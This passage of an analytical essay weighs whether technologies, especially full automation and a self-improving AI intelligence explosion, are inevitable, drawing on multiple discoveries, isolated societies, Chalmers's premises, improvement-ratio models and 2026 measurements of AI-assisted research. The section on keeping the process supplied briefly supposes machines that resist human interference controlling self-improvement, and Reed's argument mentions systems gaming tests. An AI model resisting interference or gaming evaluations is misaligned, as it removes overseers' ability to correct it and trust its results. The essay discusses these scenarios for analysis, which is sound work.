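Ni is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, Nj is the number that cite both, and Nk is the number that cite only the references. A high D suggests that researchers now use the new paper instead of the older work. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 highly cited papers with a D above 0.2. They treated two of these as a multiple when both had displaced the same earlier paper. For example, Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated a result Kurt Gödel had published in 1931. Li and colleagues found that breakthroughs tend to come in such groups and concluded that they are inevitable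 under the right intellectual conditions.

The conclusion goes further than this evidence supports. Two papers can replace the same older paper without making the same discovery, and citation counts do not show whether the authors worked independently. The index can also miss real simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that when one of two twin papers cites the other, that single citation can move the citing paper's score from 1, the maximum, to −1, the minimum. The paper proposes a different measure, based on where papers sit in the whole citation network, but some of the twins it finds are a single team's work split between two publications. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen.

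### The inventions nobody made

All these studies start with inventions that somebody made. An invention that was possible in 1850 but that nobody has thought of yet isn't on any list, so the record can't directly show how many possible inventions people miss.

A statistical model gives a rough idea of how many there might be. Suppose that each possible invention has on average m people who independently succeed in making it during some period. If the successes are random and independent, the chance that exactly k people succeed follows the Poisson distribution:

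P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

The table shows the results for four values of m.

| Average number of successful inventors (m) | Nobody succeeds | One person succeeds | Two or more succeed | Multiples as a share of inventions made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |
| 4 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 93% |

Potter's figure of 38 per cent corresponds to an average of 0.9. If the model were right, people would have missed about 41 per cent of the major inventions they could have made in the period, even though multiples were common among those they did make. More than nine in ten recorded inventions would have to be multiples for people to have missed hardly any.

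The 41 per cent is only an illustration. Inventors usually give up once they hear that a rival has succeeded, so the record understates how many would have made the same invention, and the true share of missed inventions would be lower. But Li and colleagues found that multiples do not follow a Poisson distribution. The four datasets they examined, including Merton's and Simonton's, contained more cases with many discoverers than the model predicts. This would happen if some problems attract many inventors and others almost none, in which case the simple model understates how many inventions people miss.

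Merton attached a condition that the Mechanize essay leaves out. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He thought social needs, developments within a science, or both could draw that attention. A multiple therefore shows that the knowledge and tools for an invention existed and that people in that society wanted it, but another society with the same knowledge might want something else.

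Crawford (2022) makes a similar distinction for technology, where an invention must have a market as well as be technically possible. Barnett and colleagues can reply that their theory includes economic incentives. But markets depend partly on law, taxation, public spending and custom. If changing any of these can alter which inventions people look for, the incentives are not fixed in the way that the melting point of aluminium oxide is.

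### How long inventions wait

Potter has also tried to measure how long inventions took to appear after they became possible. He asked Claude, an AI model, to estimate when each major invention on his list could first have been made. The blog (Roughly) Daily published long extracts from his results, which include estimates of both the earliest date at which an invention was plausible and the earliest date at which it would have been straightforward.

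Of 166 inventions, 64 per cent appeared within 50 years of becoming plausible, and 90 per cent within 50 years of becoming straightforward. More than half appeared within ten years of becoming straightforward. But 30 appeared more than a century after they became plausible, including eight that appeared more than a thousand years after. The delays grew shorter over time. All 60 inventions from after 1900 appeared within 50 years of becoming straightforward, and three-quarters within ten.

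These figures support the claim that modern inventions appear soon after they become possible, although they rest on a language model's guesses, as Potter acknowledges. Many of the long waits have an explanation. Early bicycles without pedals could have been built in antiquity but were of little use, and elevator brakes weren't needed until there was demand for elevators. Potter found no such reason for others, including the safety pin. The list again contains only inventions that were eventually made, so it leaves out the longest waits.

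Barnett and colleagues offer a recent example of an invention that came soon after it became possible. They infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. But OpenAI was already trying to build larger language models when the chips arrived, so the example shows how quickly people can use a new technology they are waiting for.

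### Societies that developed apart

Societies without contact are the closest thing to repeated runs of history, so they are a better test than two inventors who read the same books. Barnett and colleagues rely on the example of the Spanish and the Aztecs, who met in 1519 after their ancestors had lived apart for more than 10,000 years. Both had irrigated farming, cities laid out on grids, currency, cotton cloth, monumental stone buildings and the concept of zero. Both also had kings, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies.

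The resemblance is impressive and hard to explain unless farming societies face similar problems with a limited number of good solutions. But like a list of multiples, the comparison records only what the two societies shared. The Spanish also had iron tools, animal-drawn ploughs and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. The other societies in the essay are less useful as independent cases. The essay mentions writing in Mesopotamia, Egypt and China, but people and goods could travel across the Old World, and ideas might have spread with them.

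Shared inventions also don't show that societies made them in the same order. The Mechanize essay lists zero and the wheel as examples of convergence, but they came in different orders in different places. In the Old World, people used wheeled vehicles for thousands of years before anyone used zero as a number. The peoples of Mesoamerica, the region from central Mexico to northern Central America, had the concept of zero but never used carts.

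People in Mesoamerica knew about the wheel. Archaeologists have found small wheeled figures there, usually described as toys. Drago quotes a popular account of the Maya's raised, paved roads, which were often ten to twelve feet wide, and one of which ran for more than sixty miles. But the Maya had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels.

Some historians explain this by the lack of suitable draught animals. Mesoamerica had no horses, oxen or donkeys before the Spanish came, and a heavy cart is of little use without an animal to pull it. Drago objects that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on their backs. The llamas are not strong evidence, because they lived in the Andes, far from the Mesoamerican toymakers, and even a llama that can pull a light cart may be more useful carrying a pack on a mountain path. Handcarts are a better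 objection because they need no animal, but Europeans had used carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in the Middle Ages, so people can overlook a useful application of the wheel for a long time.

Whichever explanation is right, the case counts against a fixed order. If draught animals were the missing prerequisite, the order of inventions depends on which species happen to live nearby. If they were not, a society can have an invention and fail to use it for centuries. The toys still support the more modest claim that people cut off from the Old World could come up with the same device.

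Drago also points out that Greek craftsmen made a geared machine for predicting the movements of the heavens in the second century BC, and that nothing as complex appeared again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas, he adds, never developed states of their own. A defender of the fixed order might answer that states, wheels and complex machines did eventually reach almost everywhere. Drago replies that they spread by contact, not because each society invented them, and that a theory which always allows more time can never be shown to be wrong. This is a fair reply to a claim with no time limit. A claim that inventions appear within, say, 50 years of becoming possible could be shown to be wrong, and the wheel in Mesoamerica would count against it.

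Clancy reviews two shorter experiments from the twentieth century. The First World War divided scientists into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent. The titles of the two camps' papers grew less alike with each year of the war. If the next discoveries had been fixed, both camps should have continued in the same direction. The difference may partly reflect what each government needed for the fighting, but that would still mean social demand changed the direction of research.

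Mathematicians in the United States and the Soviet Union were partly cut off from each other for decades. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague about a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy adds that it is far from clear that the new contact greatly improved mathematics overall. The most important results may have already reached the other side or been found separately by each.

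The world has fewer isolated societies than it did in 1500, so an invention that one person makes anywhere can spread everywhere. A possibility that many people are looking for is therefore less likely to go unused. But inventors all over the world also share journals, investors and fashions, so they can neglect the same possibilities.

### Convergence in biology

Barnett and colleagues support their argument with a comparison to evolution. Vertebrates and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and squid, separately evolved camera-like eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. Biologists have long argued over what such cases show. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life were replayed from an early point, it would turn out very differently each time. Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution arrives at the same solutions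 so often that something like human intelligence was nearly inevitable.

The camera eye shows that physics allows only a few good ways to form an image, much as chemistry allows few good ways to smelt aluminium. But many lineages survive with other kinds of eye or none, and Drago observes that millions of species have survived in many different ways. Camera eyes also differ in detail. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit, while in octopuses they run behind the cells and leave no blind spot. This convergence supports the claim that those who face the same problem tend to solve it in similar ways, but it doesn't show that every lineage or society will face the same problems.

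### How much order the evidence supports

The evidence that inventions have prerequisites is very strong. No society has had telescopes without lenses, for example. Such prerequisites rule out most imaginable histories of technology, though they leave a great many possible.

The evidence on timing is good for inventions that many people are looking for, especially since 1900, when the wait has usually been years or decades. It is much poorer for inventions whose value nobody has seen, and for earlier periods, when the wait was sometimes a thousand years. Even a delay of 20 or 30 years can matter, because other things change in the meantime. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, accepts that economic conditions shape societies a great deal but argues that the route also matters. In Keller's view, Britain was bound to lose its empire, but India's path to independence displaced millions of people,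 while Canada's was slow and peaceful.

The evidence is weakest on which of the possible inventions people will pursue. Cases where several people independently invented the same thing, and parallels between isolated societies, suggest that people with similar aims and knowledge make similar things, but they show much less about whether those aims are fixed.

This supports a conditional claim about full automation. If machines that can replace workers are feasible, and many well-funded groups in several countries keep trying to build them, one will probably succeed, and any single company's decision to stay out will make little difference. Barnett and colleagues have a reasonable case for that. They also make a stronger claim, that full automation will happen whatever people choose. This also requires the groups to keep trying regardless of what governments and voters decide, and the history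 of invention cannot show that they will.

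## The argument that self-improving machines would settle the outcome

Another argument for inevitability seems to require only that people succeed once, not that they keep trying. If somebody builds a machine that is better than people at designing machines, it can design its own successor, that successor can design the next, and human choices may soon stop affecting the outcome.

I. J. Good set out this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and reasoned as follows:

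1. Designing machines is one of those activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good thought it more likely than not that such a machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. But he also claimed that human survival depends on building one early, which suggests that people could affect when it arrived.

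His second step is about what the machine could do, but an explosion requires that it does design successors and that the improvements don't shrink too fast. If the improvements shrink too fast, the machines can keep getting better forever without any of them being much better than the first.

### Chalmers's premises

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers breaks the argument into smaller steps. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

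1. People will build AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, absent defeaters.

By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades.

Chalmers offers two main arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to imitate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster.

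The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods are "extendible", meaning people can easily improve them to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, and neither is copying a brain, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so Chalmers expects AI+ to follow.

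The third premise, Good's argument, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers. If the thesis holds, that AI+ can design a system 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, which can do the same, and 49 such steps multiply intelligence by more than a hundred. The argument needs the thesis to hold only for one type of system that people can build, and only for as many steps as AI++ requires.

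Chalmers also gives a version of the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. It requires one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which rises with the first. He says the strength of the link between the two is a substantive open question.

### What could stop the process

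Chalmers uses "defeater" for anything that prevents people or machines from exercising their ability to create intelligent systems. He lists four sorts:

- Disasters, such as a nuclear war or an accident with nanotechnology, including disasters that AI systems bring about themselves.
- Shortages of energy, money or other resources.
- Disinclination. People may decide that they don't want such machines, or AI+ systems may have no motive to create successors, perhaps because people designed them that way.
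- Active prevention, by governments using legal, financial or military means, or by AI+ systems.

He thinks disinclination and prevention are the most likely of these. He does not find it obvious that prevention could succeed indefinitely, but he also does not think anything about artificial intelligence itself rules that out.

Chalmers defines defeaters narrowly because, if a defeater were anything that stops an explosion, his conclusion would be that an explosion will happen unless something stops it, which is true of any event. The narrow definition lets him make a substantive claim, that people and the machines they build have the ability to produce superintelligence. To study the rest of the argument, he sets aside choices such as refusing to build a machine or forbidding others to, but a claim of inevitability has to cover those choices. Dropping the words "absent defeaters" from his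 conclusion therefore attributes to him a claim that he does not make.

Chalmers considers one way to overcome disinclination and prevention, which is for somebody to create an AI+ whose strongest goal is to create more intelligent successors. If it were the first AI+, he thinks an explosion might be inevitable from then on. If others already existed, they might be able to control it. In either case, the outcome is not fixed until somebody builds that machine.

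### The improvement ratio

Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how each round's gain compares with the gain before it. Dividing the size of one gain by the size of the previous one gives the improvement ratio, r. If the first round gains 1 unit and r stays the same, the gains are 1, r, r², r³ and so on, and after n rounds they add up to

total = (1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

When r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 1/(1 − r). When r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. (At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, but every gain is 1, so the total is n.)

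| r | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 33.1 | none |
| 1.2 | 7.4 | 26.0 | 186.7 | none |

If each gain in intelligence is 0.8 times the previous one (r = 0.8), the machines keep improving forever, but their total gain never exceeds five times the first. At r = 1.2, the total passes 25 times the first gain after ten rounds and keeps growing. Chalmers gives an example with r = 0.5, in which a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase, then 2.5 per cent and so on. Compounded, these increases never make a machine more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original designer.

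It is hard to tell from the early rounds which case applies. After five rounds, the totals for 0.95 and 1.05 differ by only about a fifth, although the first will never exceed 20 and the second will grow without limit.

The value of r also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. If three successive machines score 100, 110 and 121, the gains are 10 and then 11 points, so r is 1.1. Measured as percentages, both gains are 10 per cent, so r is 1. Chalmers acknowledges that for almost any scale on which the argument works, there is another on which it fails. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that match the ordinary idea of being much more intelligent.

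All these totals assume that r stays constant, which it may not. If r starts at 1.2 and drops by 0.05 each round, the total after five rounds is 6.7, close to the 7.4 it would be if r stayed at 1.2. But the gains then begin to shrink, and the total never reaches 16. The total can also grow without limit when r is always below 1, if r keeps rising towards 1. For example, gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, though the total takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach 10.

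### How long each round takes

The improvement ratio compares one round with the next but leaves out how long each takes. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, described in 1985 what could happen if the rounds get shorter. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are computers, each doubling makes them think twice as fast and so halves the time until the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and points out that either this or an intelligence explosion could happen without the other.

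The table combines the two ideas, with a first round that takes two years.

| | Every round takes two years | Each round takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.8 | Total approaches 5 over decades | Total approaches 5 within four years |
| r = 1.2 | Total passes 25 after twenty years and is finite at every date | Total passes every number within four years |

If gains are fading, shorter rounds only bring the process to its limit sooner. Only the combination in the bottom right corner has a singular date. Rounds could also get longer, for instance if better machines are harder to test. If r is 1.2 and each round takes 1.2 times as long as the last, the first two years bring 1 unit, the next 2.4 years bring 1.2 units, and progress continues at a steady half a unit a year.

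Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out an infinite number of rounds of self-improvement. But he sees little reason to think that human brains are close to the physical limits of intelligence, so an intelligence explosion could end at those limits and still produce machines far more intelligent than people.

### Whether a mind can design a better one

The process cannot start if no mind can design one more capable than itself, or if human minds fall just short of that ability. Chalmers calls this a failure of takeoff. He replies that people seem able to emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on them, and that it would be surprising if the human ability to design minds stopped at exactly the human level.

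People have made programs that play chess and Go better than any human. This shows that designers can build systems that surpass them at a particular task, but an intelligence explosion requires systems that surpass their designers at design. Chalmers notes, however, that self-improvement could in principle begin in a system well below human intelligence overall, as long as it was good enough at making better versions of itself.

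### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines will approach human intelligence, but he disputes the assumption that they would then improve themselves at an accelerating rate through many rounds. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the ones left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators, but in the 2000s it produced less than one. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same pace only because companies put far more money and people into the work.

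Thorstad thinks machine researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. Machines might handle a growing body of knowledge better than humans do, but the easy discoveries would still run out. Even a small decline in each round of self-improvement becomes large after many rounds.

He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole computation gets at most ten times faster. The same applies to building hardware, which involves mining, factories and power stations, because one slow stage can hold up the rest.

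Thorstad adds that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, exponential increases in computing have brought roughly linear improvements in performance. This weakens the self-improvement argument less than it seems to, at least for games. Chess ratings use a scale on which every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Whether progress here counts as linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale, as it does for r.

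Chalmers had anticipated diminishing returns and considered them perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answered that a 10 per cent increase in ability might well lead to an increase of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. He compared Alan Turing with an average person, arguing that a relatively small difference in their ability to design things made the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the ratio would stay high through a long series of improvements. He also doubts that the difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was small. Both replies seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct support.

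Thorstad's doubts don't make the thesis false, and several readers disagreed with them when Riley Harris summarised his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. One argued that diminishing returns are compatible with accelerating growth, as long as growth also increases the number of machine researchers. Another questioned the idea of a single bottleneck, because developers who run short of one input can often use more of another. When good data is scarce, for example, they can write algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. A defender of the paper answered that Thorstad never claimed diminishing returns were decisive. Thorstad listed them among several reasons for doubt and asked for a strong argument on the other side.

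Better researchers push r up while harder problems push it down, and Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, provides a model of this contest. He defines a reproduction number, by analogy with the one for diseases:

R = (χ × a)/σ

Here a measures how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later AI research, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing, review and installation in the next system, and σ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, an extra improvement made today leads to larger extra improvements in later cycles. If R is below 1, its effect fades. R is similar to the improvement ratio, but it measures the effect of one additional gain, so overall progress can be fast even when R is below 1.

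In Burtsev's main example, any given approach to AI has a limit, and σ rises as the machines get closer to it. If x is the distance covered, from 0 today to 1 at the limit, his reference value for σ is 2/(1 − x). If χ × a stays at 3, R starts at 1.5, falls to 1 a third of the way along, and is 0.75 at the halfway point. A real period of runaway growth would then have ended by itself. A new approach to AI could move the limit further away and start another.

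Burtsev also finds that extra researchers and chips cannot speed up the feedback indefinitely, because each improvement must be built into a working system before it can help produce the next. With R at 1.2 and a one-year delay, the effect of an extra gain takes at least 3.8 years to double, however much a company spends.

### Whether better AI research produces better everything

A process that improves AI research might not improve much else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, grants that AI systems may soon do all AI research, but denies that machines isolated in a data centre could quickly become generally superintelligent. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In his view, isolated systems would learn to score well on tests of skills such as running a company without learning the skills themselves.

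Reed's main premise is that most skills take practice to acquire. AI systems are unusually good at programming because the internet holds a vast amount of code, along with people's corrections to it. For most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He also cites Mechanize, whose founders wrote *The future of AI is already written*. The company says one of its engineers typically spends a week building a training task that corrects a single observed failure in a leading model. To Reed, this doesn't look like a process in which general ability arrives all at once.

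He answers three replies:

- AI systems could learn to get more from less data. Reed says that this is no help where the relevant data does not exist at all.
- They could practise in simulations. But researchers in a data centre would have no way to check a simulation of a task they don't yet understand. Almost half of the programming solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test would be turned down by the people who maintain the software. Some information, such as what customers will pay for, doesn't exist until somebody offers them the product.
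- They could invent a method of learning on the job, and then pick up everything else after leaving the data centre. Reed doubts that they could tell a good method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

Reed calls some of this a guess, and his claim about customers speculative. The reply about learning on the job also seems stronger than he allows. People learn new jobs with a general ability that evolved for other purposes, and programming, mathematics and games might offer enough variety for machines to develop a similar ability, though it is hard to know without trying.

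Even if Reed is right, AI systems could improve themselves very quickly at the tasks AI research requires. He allows that superintelligence is possible, but thinks it would depend on businesses, governments and other organisations putting AI to use and sharing what they learn. That matters for inevitability because each of them can refuse, delay or set conditions. But many already use AI because it is useful to them, so needing their cooperation might slow the process without giving anyone much control over it.

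### What the measurements of 2026 show

AI systems already help to build their successors, which creates a feedback loop. But as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the existence of a loop does not determine how quickly the systems will improve. A system may get better at tasks that were not holding research back, and more research may fail to produce better systems.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of the loop. Cunningham works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. He and his co-authors ask whether progress in AI would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their answer depends on three quantities:

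1. How much harder research gets. They define the efficiency of AI algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. In the estimates they use, efficiency has tripled every year, but so has the effort that goes into research. So to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency does. They express this as a return to research of 1.
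2. How much efficiency improves AI. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.
3. How much better AI improves research. From what engineers report about their own productivity, they estimate that each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9 per cent since AI coding agents came into use.

So when efficiency triples, keeping up the pace takes about three times the research effort, and the improved AI supplies a little under twice. The loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself. The condition is that the product of the three quantities exceeds 1:

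1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

The index gains 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, the base of natural logarithms. For the product to reach 1, each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. If one measures gains in percentages over equal periods, a product above 1 corresponds to an improvement ratio above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. They see ample evidence that the 9 per cent has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The result is also sensitive to the growth in efficiency, which other estimates put at 3.5 or even 10 times a year. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. But if total research effort is growing faster than the calculation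 assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. This is possible, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. It is therefore uncertain whether the threshold has been passed, but the calculation shows which numbers AI companies would have to publish to settle the question.

The more direct evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collect is hard to convert into a ratio.

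| Measure | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of technical workers | AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, by their own estimate | Whether people can judge this accurately |
| Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview | Productivity gain of roughly 4 times, also self-reported | The same, and whether research as a whole speeds up as much |
| Code that each engineer adds per day | About 8 times as many lines in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Whether more code means better AI |
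| Tests of AI research tasks | Models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but often fail at complex debugging | How they would do on the problems of training a real model |

The productivity figures show how much AI helps at one moment. The improvement ratio depends on how much more a slightly better system would help, and whether that extra help would produce a still better one. A large but constant benefit would speed up research without making the speedup self-reinforcing. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of what researchers gain from a more capable model, which would come much closer to measuring the ratio.

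Their models also allow for something like Reed's scenario, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. They also expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help more with some parts of building a model than with others. For example, suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computing power. If AI reduces one to almost nothing and doesn't change the other, the total computing power needed falls by only about half, and the spurt ends.

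Rapid progress by itself is weak evidence about the ratio R. Burtsev shows that a system can advance quickly with R below 1 if people keep adding researchers and computers, and that R can rise above 1 some time before the acceleration becomes visible. R can also be above 1 for the industry while below 1 in every company. For example, a gain at either of two laboratories might lead to a further gain of 0.7 at that laboratory and 0.4 at the other. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, but across both, each gain would lead to 1.1 more. In that case, one company's withdrawal or a rule about what laboratories share could make a large difference.

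### Starting the process and keeping it supplied

A measurement that put the ratio clearly above 1 would be alarming to many people and welcome to others, but it would not establish that the outcome was inevitable. When Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining, they mean that it continues without any growth in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power. Those inputs are still there. A standard form of their simplest model is

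dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the efficiency of algorithms, L is the amount of research labour, and λ and β are constants. If β is below 0, growth accelerates for as long as L stays where it is. If L falls to zero, then dA/dt is zero whatever the value of β. Burtsev's model has the same property, because a term for baseline research productivity multiplies the rest of the equation.

Machines might come to provide the inputs themselves, by doing the research and earning money to pay for more chips and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a larger version of their model. The loop would make the process less dependent on any one group of human researchers, but the money would still come from customers and investors, and the chips and electricity from factories and power stations that governments can regulate. Cunningham and colleagues note that political and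 regulatory limits could substantially slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for acceleration were met.

If the process were fast enough, people could have little time to act, and if machines that resist interference controlled it, people might have no way to act. In that case the outcome would become inevitable at some point after the process had started. Until then, it would depend on whether people chose to start the process and keep it running. Vinge thought competition would leave them no real choice, but that is a claim about how companies and governments behave, which the value of r can't establish.

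## The argument that events and choices decide the path

If a technological outcome depends on people starting a process and keeping it going, anyone who calls the outcome inevitable has to explain why people will do both. Critics argue that the usual explanations assume conditions that people can change.

### What the claim holds constant

Barnett and colleagues base their explanation on physical constraints and "unavoidable economic incentives". In their example, a worker with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room she is cleaning, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any workers. They think the same is true of virtually every job, so machines that replace workers will outcompete machines that only help them.

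This reasoning makes several assumptions about the people who buy, sell and regulate the robots:

- Motives: customers and employers go on preferring whatever does the job most cheaply.
- Funding: investors and governments keep paying for the research until it succeeds.
- Institutions: the law allows companies to build such machines, own them and keep the profits.
- Rivalry: each company or country expects that if it stops, another will carry on.
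- No effective coordination: the rivals can't make an agreement that each of them is able to check and willing to trust.

None of these conditions is a law of physics. Stating them changes the claim "machines will replace all workers" to "machines will replace all workers if they are feasible and these conditions persist".

Suppose that each of the five conditions has a 90 per cent chance of lasting long enough, independently of the others. The chance that all five last is then only 59 per cent (0.9⁵). The real chance of the outcome could be higher, because the technology might arrive even if one condition failed, and because the conditions support one another. But the outcome would be inevitable only if the conditions lasted no matter what people did to end them.

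But Barnett and colleagues argue that any country that refuses advanced AI will quickly fall far behind, so a country that cuts off funding or bans the machines will soon have strong reasons to reverse that decision. If they are right, rivalry can restore the other conditions when they fail, so the argument depends mostly on rivalry and the lack of coordination.

Rivalry forces a country to build a technology only if building is the better choice whatever the other side does. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the outcome might be worth 4 to a country that builds alone, 3 if neither side builds, 1 if both build and 0 if only the other side builds. Building is then better whether the other side refrains (4 against 3) or builds (1 against 0), even though both sides would be better off if neither built than if both did.

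In *On Inevitability* (2026), Borretti denies that the United States and China face this dilemma over superintelligence, because he thinks it would destroy whoever built it. If every outcome in which anyone builds is worth 0, a country never gains by building, and it loses 3 by building when the other side holds back. But this removes the reason to race only if both governments believe that superintelligence would destroy its builder. A government that thinks the danger is small, or trusts its own engineers to control the machine, still has a reason to race.

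People can also change economic incentives directly. Drago gives the example of renewable energy, which for a long time could not compete with coal and oil. Governments subsidised it and investors backed it anyway, until it became cheap enough to compete.

Allan Dafoe, a social scientist at Google DeepMind, doubts that early choices like these often change the long-run result. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that claims of path dependence in technology are probably overstated, because some technologies are much more viable than others. On that view, subsidies only made solar power cheap sooner. But solar panels became cheap largely because factories made so many of them, so it is hard to say how long the change would have taken without the subsidies.

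### Whether single events change the destination

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. He was right; a satellite had malfunctioned. Critics of inevitability use this case to argue that a few people at a few moments have most of the influence over history. If so, small differences at those moments could add up and send history in very different directions.

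Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, since his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. But a nuclear war would have delayed the development of computers by decades, or ended it. So anyone who calls a technology inevitable has to make an exception for catastrophes, as Chalmers does when he lists disasters among his defeaters. The case doesn't show that the survivors, once they had factories again, would have developed different machines. Petrov's decision was about using existing weapons, so it is better evidence that politics could have gone differently than that technology could have.

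Whether small differences add up depends on how strongly later pressures correct them. Suppose each event shifts the course of technology by a random amount, typically 1 unit. If nothing corrects these shifts, the typical distance from the original course grows with the square root of the number of events, reaching 10 units after 100 events. If pressures such as cost undo half of the existing deviation before each new event, the typical distance never exceeds about 1.2 units. If they undo only a tenth each time, it levels off at about 2.3 units.

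A believer in inevitability can accept that history is full of accidents, as long as something keeps correcting their effects. The belief is harder to reconcile with some events having far more influence than others, because one enormous shock can push a society so far off its path that it never returns.

Dafoe offers an example of correction in the economies of Germany and Japan, which returned to roughly their pre-war growth paths soon after the Second World War. But other countries had kept their factories and knowledge and could help. After a worldwide nuclear war, there might be nobody able to help. Dafoe also thinks the ideas and character of key individuals matter a great deal at pivotal moments, which is one reason he advises the leaders of an AI company.

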